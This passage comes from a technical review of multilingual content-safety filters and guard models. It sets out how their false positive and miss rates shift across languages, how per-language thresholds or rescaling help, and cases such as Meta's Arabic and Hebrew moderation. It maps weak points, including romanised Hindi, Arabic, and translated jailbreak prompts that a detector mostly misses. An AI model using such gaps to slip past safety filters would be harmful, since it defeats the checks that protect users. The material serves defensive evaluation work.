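| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| ShieldAgent | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| AgentDoG | 2.4 | 7.2 |

The researchers had predicted more changes where the log does not repeat the request, since the filter then depends on the translated version. The first five filters instead showed more changes where the log does repeat it. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* suggests that these filters react to a mismatch between the English restatement and the translated request. The last four filters, which mostly blocked more harmless steps after translation, fit the prediction. They may treat a request in another language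 as suspicious in itself, as HaloGuard's early version did with unfamiliar scripts.

The evidence for a conflict is weaker than it looks, because the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and English rewordings produced the same pattern. For TS-Guard, the adjusted flip rate after rewording was 2.1 points where the log repeated the request and 0.2 where it didn't. Translation added about two points over rewording, whether or not the log contained an English restatement that could conflict with the translated request. A mismatch in wording may explain why steps that repeat the request flip more.

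A direct test would be to translate the log as well, so that the whole input is in one language. If the verdicts went back to what they were in English, the mismatch would be the cause, and if they stayed changed, the cause would be the language itself. LinguaGuardBench does not include this condition.

### When the policy changes language too

LinguaGuardBench kept the filters' instructions in English. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* varied the language of the policy as well. It used 30 questions related to asylum, such as how an Iranian refugee's parents could legally send money abroad, each in English and in a Farsi translation that a person had checked. Three assistants (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) answered all 60 versions, producing 180 replies.

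Three filters then scored every reply twice, once against an English policy and once against the same policy in Farsi. The policy covered more than harm. It also required replies to be accurate, practical and respectful, and to recommend professional advice on medical or legal matters. One of the experimenters, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience of refugee issues, scored the replies by hand for comparison. These are the averages across the three assistants:

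| Filter and measure | Language of reply | Human | English policy | Farsi policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge, score from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe) | English | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| | Farsi | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Glider, score from 0 (harmful) to 4 (safe) | English | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| | Farsi | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5-nano, replies flagged out of 90 | English | 2 | 18 | 7 |
| | Farsi | 5 | 11 | 13 |

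Glider was the most sensitive to the policy's language. Changing the language moved its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 of the 180 replies (43%). FlowJudge's score moved that much for only three replies, but it gave nearly everything a high score, which may explain its consistency. GPT-5-nano, which gives only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict on about 15% of replies.

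Glider and FlowJudge seem to have had more trouble following a policy in Farsi than combining two languages. Both filters were closer to the human scores when the policy was in English, even for Farsi replies, where a Farsi policy would have avoided the mismatch. GPT-5-nano was the exception. It flagged 18 English replies under the English policy, far more than the human did, but only seven under the Farsi policy.

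The filters' written explanations also got worse in Farsi. Glider cited names and terms that were not in the reply, and one verdict based on the Farsi policy assumed the user was Syrian, though nobody had mentioned a nationality. GPT-5-nano sometimes confused the user's question with the assistant's reply, especially in Farsi.

The experiment is small, with 30 questions and one human scorer. Glider and FlowJudge scored each reply once per policy, and GPT-5-nano's figure is an average of three runs. There was no equivalent of the whitespace edit to show how often the verdicts would have changed anyway. Glider's 43% is therefore a reason for caution about using it with a Farsi policy, but a poor estimate for filters generally. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), Mozilla.ai says it is preparing further English-Farsi and English-Spanish tests.

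### Whether to translate the policy

Larger tests of policy language have studied language models that grade quality rather than filters that block harm. The tasks are similar because in both, a model decides whether a text meets written criteria.

Most of this evidence favours keeping the grading criteria in English. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained models to grade answers in Spanish and Basque. Models trained with the criteria in English reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for models trained on fully translated material. Far less text is available in Basque than in Spanish, so the advantage of English criteria isn't limited to well-resourced languages.

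In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had GPT-4o check whether coding agents had met the requirements of 20 software tasks. With both the instructions and the requirements in Hindi, it judged that 42.8% of the requirements had been met. With the instructions in English and the requirements still in Hindi, the figure fell to 23.2%, although the agents' work was identical. In Arabic, the two arrangements gave almost the same result, 23.7% and 24.1%. No human checked which verdicts were right, so the Hindi result shows that mixing languages can greatly change the verdicts, but not that it makes them less accurate.

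Mixing languages doesn't always make a model's judgments less stable. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, asked four models to choose the better of two answers, then repeated the question in Chinese and in a mixture of Chinese and English. The models changed 11.1% to 14.4% of their choices in Chinese and 10.7% to 12.9% in the mixture. When the models compared an English answer with its Chinese translation, they usually called it a tie, and when they chose one, it was more often the Chinese version.

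How a rule is phrased may matter as much as its language. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) gave six inexpensive models 12 rules, in Korean and in English, for judging support conversations. They measured agreement between models from different companies with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On short Korean test conversations, agreement on positively phrased rules was 0.83 with Korean rules and 0.89 with English ones. When the same rules were phrased negatively, agreement fell to 0.51 with Korean rules and 0.78 with English ones.

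The gap between Korean and English rules was wider when the conversations were in English (0.20) than when they were in Korean (0.13). A language mismatch therefore seems to increase disagreement, but Korean rules led to more disagreement than English rules even when the conversations were also in Korean. Han and Kim measured only whether verdicts were consistent. A language model wrote all the rules, so awkward Korean phrasing could account for part of the gap.

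In one of their cases, a rule required the counsellor to end with a summary, and its Korean negative version said that the counsellor does not finish without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but then marked the rule as broken. Safety policies contain many similar rules, including prohibitions, conditions and exceptions for medical or legal use. An operator who needs a policy in the local language can lower the risk of such errors by stating each rule positively where possible.

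## How a single threshold produces different errors in each language

If an operator chooses a threshold using English messages and applies it to every language, the error rates will match only if messages in the other languages score as they do in English. Scores in another language can shift, so that harmless and harmful messages both score higher than in English, or both score lower. The two kinds of message can also score closer together, so that their scores overlap and many harmless messages score as high as harmful ones. A different threshold for that language can correct a shift but not an overlap.

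### Four languages at one threshold

Take an invented filter whose scores in each language follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a variance of 1. It blocks every message that scores 2 or more. These are raw scores, before the filter converts them to the range from 0 to 1. If harmless messages score *a* on average and harmful ones score *b*, then

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(2 − a)

miss rate = Φ(2 − b)

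where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In English, a is 0 and b is 3. The threshold is two standard deviations above the harmless average, so 2.3% of harmless messages reach it. It is one standard deviation below the harmful average, so 15.9% of harmful messages fall short of it. The last column of the table assumes that 1% of messages are harmful.

| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | False positive rate | Miss rate | AUC | Share of blocks that are correct |
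|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 3 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.98 | 27% |
| B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.98 | 12% |
| C | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 0.98 | 53% |
| D | 0.5 | 2 | 6.7% | 50% | 0.86 | 7% |

Scores in language B are half a point higher than in English, so the filter blocks about three times as many harmless messages but misses fewer harmful ones. Scores in language C are half a point lower than in English, so the filter blocks fewer harmless messages but misses more harmful ones. The filter separates harmful from harmless messages equally well in all three languages, and thresholds of 2.5 for B and 1.5 for C would give both languages the same error rates as English.

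The filter produces more false positives and more misses in language D than in English. Harmless messages in D score higher than harmless English ones, and harmful messages score lower, so the two groups' scores overlap more. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would cut false positives to the English rate but increase misses to 69%.

B and D have the same false positive rate, so a test of only harmless messages would show no difference between them. On such a test, the filter would appear to work best in C, which also has the highest share of correct blocks. But the filter misses nearly twice as many harmful messages in C as in English.

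In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) made the same distinction for English comments that mention different social groups. For each group, they calculated the usual AUC on only the comments that mention it, and a second AUC that compares harmless comments mentioning the group with toxic comments that don't. If the first is high and the second is low, a toxicity filter can still rank comments about the group correctly but scores them all too high.

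In simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual", an early version of Perspective separated toxic from harmless almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. A second AUC, comparing harmless sentences with the word to toxic sentences without it, was 0.43, which means the harmless sentences scored higher more often than not. Google then added harmless training examples containing such words, and the second AUC rose to 0.91. But in short real comments that mentioned gay people, the early version's scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost completely. The simple sentences had made the problem look more like a uniform upward shift in scores than it was.

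Error rates can also make a greater overlap between harmless and harmful scores look like a shift in both. In the Bangla test described earlier, romanising the prompts raised Llama Guard 3's false positives and lowered its misses, as a shift towards higher scores would. But if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the invented example, the filter's published error rates imply that the distance between the average harmless and harmful scores shrank from about 2.1 standard deviations to 0.8. IndicGuard's false positives fell and its misses rose, and its distance shrank from about 1.8 to 1.3. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a new threshold would have recovered only part of the accuracy either filter lost.

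### German comments that score too high

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, tested Perspective, a filter that many websites were using, on 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and on machine translations of the same tweets into English. The German versions scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations.

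A small difference in typical scores can greatly change how many messages pass a high threshold. At 0.7, the threshold that Perspective recommended, a website would have removed about ten times as many of these tweets in German as in English. German is one of the best-resourced languages, so a shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation. Tweets without letters such as "ä" and "ö" had the same problem, so those letters don't explain it. More than 10% of all German results were one of a handful of exact scores, which points to a fault in the model.

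It is less clear whether this was a pure shift. The gap between the German and English scores grew as the German score rose, with a correlation of 0.9, whereas a pure shift would produce a constant gap. But much of that correlation arises because most English translations scored close to zero, so the gap nearly equalled the German score. Nobody had labelled the tweets as toxic or harmless, so the study can't show whether the scores of the two groups overlapped more in German.

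Machine translation can soften insults, which would lower the English scores. Nogara and colleagues checked this by translating Italian tweets into both German and English, and found a similar difference. The results date from 2023. Perspective API will close at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Distinguishing a shift from an overlap requires labelled examples of harmful and harmless text in each language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* uses such examples from HateCheck, a set of short English test sentences about hate speech, and its versions in ten other languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the sentences.

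The harmless sentences, between 882 and 973 per language, are "contrast cases" that resemble hate speech. Some quote a hateful remark to condemn it, and others mention a minority group or use a swear word for emphasis. The English ones also include slurs that members of a group use about themselves. The harmful sentences, about 140 per language, express hatred without slurs, swearing or open insults. A system that reacts mainly to alarming words should therefore get both kinds wrong.

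The researchers tested five openly available systems: a keyword list that flags any sentence containing a listed word, a multilingual toxicity classifier, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard-Qwen. The table gives the percentage of harmless sentences that each system flagged, then the percentage of hateful sentences that it missed, in seven of the languages.

| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
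|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi, romanised | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

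The researchers chose sentences that are easy to misjudge, so these rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary messages. The differences between languages are more informative than the rates themselves.

To find out how hard the sentences are for people, the researchers used the labels native speakers gave them when HateCheck was built. They calculated each annotator's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences marked hateful and the share of harmless ones marked harmless. For a yes-or-no decision this equals the AUC, so they could compare it with the systems' AUC scores. The comparison slightly favours the systems, because the AUC reflects their whole ranking and a badly chosen threshold doesn't lower it. The keyword list gives no scores, so its column shows balanced accuracy.

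| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Toxicity classifier | Keyword list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Hindi, romanised | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

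Across five systems and eleven languages, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of 55 pairs. The exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three safety filters in French. The French result is weak evidence that the filters work well, because the annotators themselves marked 55% of the harmless French sentences as hateful. The English standard is unusually high because the English set kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed, but the systems also did reliably worse in 46 of the 50 pairs in other languages.

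### When one error rises as the other falls

If scores only shift between languages, a language with more false positives should have fewer misses. The researchers call this pattern coupling. They measured it by ranking the eleven languages by false positive rate and by miss rate, then correlating the two rankings. In the invented example, English, B and C would give a correlation of −1. Adding D, which has more of both errors, would bring it to about −0.1.

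The keyword list had a correlation of −0.91. Its errors depended on how many of a language's words were on the list. It included many English words, so it flagged more than half of the harmless English sentences, but it had so few matches in Arabic that it flagged almost nothing and missed all the hateful sentences. A longer list wouldn't have solved this. Putting very common words back on it reduced misses in English from 61% to 46% but raised false positives from 53% to 70%. The list often caught hateful sentences because they named a group, with words such as "gay" or "black", and those words also caused many of its false positives.

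The toxicity classifier also had strong coupling, with a correlation of −0.73 at its default threshold of 0.5 and −0.88 at 0.7. A gap in a word list can't be the reason, because the classifier learned from labelled examples. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the same threshold, it flagged 58% of harmless sentences in Portuguese and 42% in French, but missed 25% of hateful sentences in Portuguese and 54% in French.

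This looks like languages B and C, but with severe overlap between harmless and hateful sentences. The classifier's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language, and in French it flagged harmless sentences nearly as often as hateful ones. When a system can hardly tell the two apart, anything that makes it flag more hateful sentences will almost inevitably make it flag more harmless ones too. Setting a separate threshold for each language could make the error rates more equal, but the classifier would still sort these sentences little better than chance.

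The smaller Qwen3Guard showed no clear coupling between false positives and misses, with a correlation of −0.23, but its scores were still not equally good in every language. It flagged between 40% and 50% of harmless sentences in ten of the eleven languages, while its miss rate ranged from 15% in English to 50% in Arabic and 72% in romanised Hindi. Coupling can show that a shift in scores determines which error a language gets, but a low correlation can mean either that a filter works evenly across languages or that it has another problem.

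### Arabic and romanised Hindi

Larger filters helped most languages but did little for Arabic and romanised Hindi. The average AUC across the other nine languages rose from 0.65 for the smaller Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. The AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi. The gap between the best-served and worst-served languages therefore grew as the filters improved. The larger Qwen3Guard missed more hateful sentences in Arabic than the smaller one, 63% compared with 50%, although it flagged fewer harmless ones.

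Romanised Hindi shows that a low false positive rate can be misleading by itself. The keyword list flagged no harmless sentences, because its Hindi words are in Devanagari and the test sentences are in Latin letters. The three safety filters also flagged fewer harmless sentences in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they missed more hateful ones. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of the harmless sentences and 23% of the hateful ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the hateful sentences. Its AUC was higher in romanised Hindi than in any other language but still only 0.64, even though native speakers had little trouble with the sentences.

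The PolyGuard filter had high rates of both errors in Arabic. It flagged 69% of harmless Arabic sentences, the highest rate of the eleven languages. It also missed 16% of hateful ones, compared with at most 6% in any other language except Hindi. PolyGuard's developers had included Arabic in its training, so the errors weren't due to a complete lack of Arabic data.

The evidence for extra misses in Arabic is stronger than the evidence for extra false positives. PolyGuard flagged between 57% and 69% of harmless sentences across all eleven languages, a range no wider than chance would produce, according to the study's own statistical test. The sentences come from a limited number of templates, so hundreds of them provide less evidence than hundreds of independent messages would. HaloGuard's results for Hindi and Thai, described earlier, show both errors in the same language more clearly, since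 its false positive rates there were about 40 points above its English rate.

### How far the hate speech results apply

Developers built the safety filters to judge requests to an AI assistant, but HateCheck consists of statements rather than requests. A filter with a broad policy might also flag a sentence that quotes hateful language even if the speaker condemns it. This could explain some of the high false positive rates, but it doesn't explain why misses rose so much in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

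The sentences in different languages aren't translations of one another, so some languages may have harder examples. The native speakers' accuracy provides a partial check on this. They were about as accurate in Arabic (0.86) as in Mandarin (0.85), but PolyGuard's AUC was 0.59 in Arabic and 0.77 in Mandarin.

A filter's accuracy on hate speech may not predict its accuracy on other harms, such as requests for help with a weapon or instructions planted in an email. In the work on assistants described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found larger gaps between languages for physical harms than for discrimination, so the ranking of languages could also change with the type of harm.

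The researchers have a commercial interest in how people read these results. Two of them founded Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and the third advises it. They argue that a filter should judge what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, because such acts are similar across languages even though the words differ. Their experiment shows that five existing systems perform poorly on sentences that share surface features, but they acknowledge it doesn't show that a system built on their approach would do better. They tested none of Tuteliq's products. They released each system's output for every sentence, so others can check the figures.

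### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram is an earlier case of a system making different errors in two languages. During the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021, civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian posts and failing to stop incitement. The Oversight Board, which Meta had launched to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination, and Meta commissioned one from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) announced the results that September in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*.

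BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and more often failed to remove Hebrew content that broke its rules. Both errors occurred in both languages. Meta's systems also detected possible violations that no user had yet reported at a much higher rate in Arabic. BSR attributed this largely to policies based on US terrorism law and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

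Without a classifier, automatic detection of hostile speech in Hebrew produced no false positives but missed everything, as the keyword list did in romanised Hindi. Hebrew speakers therefore depended more on human moderators, and Meta had lost some of its Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the violence.

BSR judged that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate in the Palestinian dialect. The dialect is less common than some others, and the training labels came from human reviewers who didn't always know it. A classifier trained on such labels learns the reviewers' mistakes. But BSR published no error rates by dialect, so readers can't tell from its review whether Palestinian posts got higher scores overall or whether the scores of harmless and hostile posts overlapped more.

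Meta's policies and moderation process contributed to the errors along with its classifiers. Its rules prohibited praise for organisations that the US government lists as terrorist, and made no exception for Hamas as the governing body in Gaza. Meta received up to ten times the usual number of cases on peak days, and may have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. A worker at an outside contractor added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list, confusing one of the holiest mosques in Islam with an armed group of a similar name.

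BSR had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules, so a higher removal rate in Arabic can't by itself prove unequal treatment. BSR therefore also relied on individual cases and interviews. It concluded that Meta's policies and practices were unintentionally biased against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, and found no evidence of deliberate bias.

In its reply, Meta (2022) said it had launched a Hebrew classifier and begun experimenting with one that could recognise Arabic dialects. It added that publishing the reply didn't mean it accepted BSR's findings. A year later, Meta (2023) marked work on the Hebrew classifier as complete. But according to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally soon after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data.

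Meta also temporarily lowered its thresholds for automatic removal, and the Oversight Board found that this had made mistaken removals more likely. Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the threshold was cut from 80% to 40% in the region and to 25% for Palestinian areas. Because these thresholds were set by location, they may have affected anyone posting from those areas, whatever their language.

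Meta (2024) reported that it had added moderators for Hebrew and was sending Arabic posts to more suitable reviewers. But the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argued in *Israel and Palestine* that Meta still removed too much Palestinian content and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. A Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre described internal documents showing that Meta had no measure of "policy precision" for Hebrew. Meta replied that it checked accuracy in Hebrew in several ways, including reviews by Hebrew speakers.

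In November 2024 Meta launched a system that identifies Arabic dialects and sends posts to the moderators most likely to understand them. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors, and says it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. It dropped plans to track hate speech according to which group is targeted, citing limited resources.

Meta has since started to replace more of its moderation tools, and it says its newer AI systems will catch more severe violations with fewer mistaken removals (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. With hundreds of billions of posts and comments, that could still be hundreds of millions of mistakes, and a worldwide figure doesn't show how many were in Arabic. Meta's final update on the BSR review gives no error rates for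 Arabic or Hebrew, so it doesn't show whether the difference between them has narrowed.

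## Setting a threshold for each language and the openings it leaves

An operator can correct a shift in scores by giving each language its own threshold. The system identifies the language of a message, then compares the filter's score with the threshold for that language. To choose the thresholds, the operator needs labelled messages in each language and a rule for trading false positives against false negatives.

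### Three rules for choosing a threshold

One rule gives every language the same false positive rate. If the target rate is α, the threshold for language L is

t(L) = the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores in L

For a target false positive rate of 1%, the operator scores 1,000 harmless messages and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. This requires only harmless examples, which are easy to find because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. But if 1% of the sample is actually harmful, those messages could fill most of the top 1% of scores and push the threshold far too high.

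Another rule gives every language the same miss rate, β:

t(L) = the β quantile of the harmful scores in L

This takes harmful examples, which are scarce in most languages.

The operator can also look for the lowest expected cost. Suppose a share π of messages is harmful, blocking a harmless message costs c₁ and passing a harmful one costs c₂. The average cost per message at threshold t is

cost(t) = (1 − π) × c₁ × false positive rate(t) + π × c₂ × miss rate(t)

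and the operator picks the t that makes it smallest. If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, this means blocking whenever the score is at least c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). For example, if a miss costs 22 times as much as a wrongful block, the filter should block at a probability of about 4%. The same threshold then suits every language, as long as the scores are calibrated in each one and the costs don't differ.

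### New thresholds for the four languages

In the invented example from the previous section, the filter blocks at a score of 2 in every language. If 1% of messages are harmful, 2 is the best threshold for English when a miss is counted as about 22 times as bad as a wrongful block. The scores for B and C differ from English only by a shift, so all three rules give the thresholds already stated, 2.5 for B and 1.5 for C, and both languages then have the same error rates as English.

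The rules give different results in language D, where the scores of harmless and harmful messages overlap more. The last two columns show the number of errors in a million messages written in D.

| Rule for language D | Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold as English | 2 | 6.7% | 50% | 66,100 | 5,000 |
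| Same false positive rate as English | 2.5 | 2.3% | 69% | 22,500 | 6,900 |
| Same miss rate as English | 1 | 31% | 16% | 305,500 | 1,600 |
| Lowest expected cost | 2.25 | 4.0% | 60% | 39,700 | 6,000 |

Matching the English miss rate would make the service close to unusable in D, because the filter would block almost one in three harmless messages. Matching the English false positive rate would let more than two-thirds of harmful messages through. The threshold with the lowest total penalty is between these two, but the totals at 2, 2.25 and 2.5 are within 3% of one another, so a small change in the assumed penalties would change the choice.

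### Rescaling the scores instead

Temperature scaling leaves the threshold alone and changes the scores. It divides the filter's raw values by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into a probability. If g is the gap between the raw values for "unsafe" and "safe", the score becomes

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

In the earlier example, a gap of 2 gave a score of 0.88. When T is 2, the same gap gives 0.73. A temperature above 1 therefore makes an overconfident filter less confident. To fit T, the operator tries different values on labelled examples and keeps the one that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall.

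With a separate T for each language and one threshold τ for all of them, the filter blocks when

g ≥ T × ln(τ / (1 − τ))

At a threshold of 0.9, the gap has to reach 2.2 if the temperature T is 1 and 3.3 if T is 1.5. Setting a temperature for each language therefore has the same effect on blocking as setting a threshold for each language. Unlike a separate threshold, it also makes the scores more accurate as probabilities, which the lowest-cost rule depends on.

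Dividing by T never changes the order of the scores, so it can't reduce the overlap in D. It also can't move a score across 0.5, since a positive gap stays positive. Correcting a constant shift like the one in B requires adding a constant as well as dividing by a temperature.

### A test on 25 decision models

In November 2026, Du, Nguyen and colleagues tried both methods on 25 open "decision models" in 14 languages for *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. A decision model assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of options, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. An application accepts the top option if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise refers the question elsewhere, so the threshold decides which answers to trust rather than which messages to block. Content safety was only one of seven task categories, which also included knowledge, reasoning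 and tool use.

For each model, the researchers found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. They applied this threshold to the same questions in other languages, then fitted a new one for each language on 50, 200 or 500 labelled items and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Language | Accuracy at the English threshold | Own threshold, 50 items | Own threshold, 200 items | Own threshold, 500 items | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
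|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 90.0% | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 60% |
| Swahili | 90.6% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 62% |
| Thai | 91.8% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 67% |
| Arabic | 92.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 72% |
| German | 93.6% | 93.8% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 80% |
| **Average of 13 languages** | 92.6% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 73% |

At the English threshold, 5% of accepted answers were wrong in English and 10% in Tamil. The thresholds failed because confidence fell by only 1.8 points on average outside English, while accuracy fell by 3.5. A few hundred labelled items were enough to bring the accuracy of accepted answers almost back to 95%.

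Raising the threshold reduces the share of answers accepted, as the last column shows. The models accepted about 85% of answers in English. In Tamil they accepted 80% at the English threshold and only 60% once the threshold was high enough for 95% accuracy. The other 40% would have to be decided another way. The models accepted fewer Tamil answers partly because they got more questions wrong and partly because their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.90 on the English versions. Tamil is therefore closer to language D than to B or C.

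Temperature scaling helped less than the new thresholds. With 500 items per language, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.1% to 2.9%, but with 50 items it made no difference. A temperature fitted on English overcorrected in other languages, where models went from 2.7 points overconfident to 2.1 points underconfident. For two models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, even the best single temperature made calibration worse.

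The threshold results pool all the tasks, and a safety filter would probably do worse than the average. On safety tasks, accuracy outside English fell by 4.3 points but confidence fell by only 1.3. In Swahili, confidence on these tasks fell 11.6 points less than accuracy. The study also counts a harmful request labelled safe and a harmless one labelled harmful as equal errors, so its figures can't be converted into a false positive rate and a miss rate. The figures may also understate the losses, since a language model translated about a fifth of the items outside English and the models did better on machine-translated items.

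### When a new threshold is enough

Sometimes a detector that looks useless only needs a different threshold. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested six watermarking schemes on three families of models in 11 languages. Watermarks are statistical patterns that some AI models leave in their text so that software can recognise it later. Watermark detectors aren't safety filters, but they also score a text and compare the score with a threshold. The study compared one shared threshold, set on unwatermarked text from all the languages together, with a separate threshold for each language.

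In one combination of scheme and model, the shared threshold detected no watermarked text in any language, although the average AUC was 0.99. Separate thresholds for each language raised the detection rate to 80%. When the false positive target is strict, a shared threshold depends heavily on the language whose unwatermarked text scores highest. With 11 equally common languages and a target of 1%, a single language could account for all the allowed false positives if 11% of its unwatermarked text scored above all other text.

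That case was unusual. In 12 of the 18 combinations with base models (models without chat training), separate thresholds changed the average detection rate by less than a point, because the shared one already worked. In the chat version of the failed combination, the AUC was 0.85, but separate thresholds raised detection only from 4% to 15%. Nemecek and colleagues treat a detection rate near zero with an AUC well above 0.5 as a calibration failure, which a new threshold should fix. The chat result shows that such an AUC isn't enough for a new threshold to fix detection when the allowed false positive rate is very low.

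*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for an actual safety filter. The filter represents each prompt's meaning as a list of 1,024 numbers and scores the prompt by its similarity to the closest match in a codebook of 13,811 harmful English prompts. The researchers used two translation systems to translate harmful and harmless English test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows the Google Translate version of one of their four test sets, first at one fixed threshold and then with a threshold for each language aimed at a false positive rate of 1%.

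| Language | False positive rate, fixed threshold | Miss rate, fixed threshold | Own threshold | False positive rate, own threshold | Miss rate, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 2% | 0.79 | 1.3% | 73% |
| Russian | 55% | 9% | 0.75 | 1.3% | 76% |
| Chinese | 52% | 11% | 0.75 | 1.5% | 75% |
| Arabic | 46% | 17% | 0.74 | 1.7% | 76% |

At the fixed threshold, the filter blocked harmless prompts most often in English, probably because the codebook is in English and any English prompt resembles its entries more closely than a translation does. Which language gets more false positives depends on how a filter works, and English doesn't always get the fewest. With a separate threshold for each language, both error rates were nearly equal across languages, so most of the difference had come from a shift in scores. But the filter then missed about three-quarters of harmful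 prompts in every language. On the most varied test set, it missed more than nine in ten, and no threshold would have made it effective.

The right threshold also depended on the translation system and the test set. When the other translation system produced the Arabic prompts, the false positive rate at the fixed threshold was 29% instead of 46%. A threshold fitted on machine-translated text may therefore not suit what people write themselves. On three of the four test sets, English needed a higher threshold than most or all of the translations. On the fourth, one table in the paper lists English at 0.60 and the translations at 0.70, while a more detailed table lists English at 0.68 and the translations at about 0.66. The two tables give incompatible error rates, so the apparent reversal in the first table may be a mistake.

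### Making both errors equal

For language D, the operator can match the English rate of either error but not both. To make both rates equal across all languages, the operator must make the other languages match D. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called this condition "equalised odds", meaning that each group has the same false positive rate and the same rate of correct detection. They showed how to achieve it for any existing classifier by adjusting its decisions separately for each group.

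The adjustment often involves chance. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) explains that each group gets two thresholds, and the system decides at random when a score falls between them. To match English to D's rates at the shared threshold, the operator could lower the English threshold to 1.13 and block a random 52% of the messages that reach it. English would then have a false positive rate of 6.7% and a miss rate of 50%. The filter would be worse for English speakers and no better for speakers of D, and two people who sent the same message could get different results.

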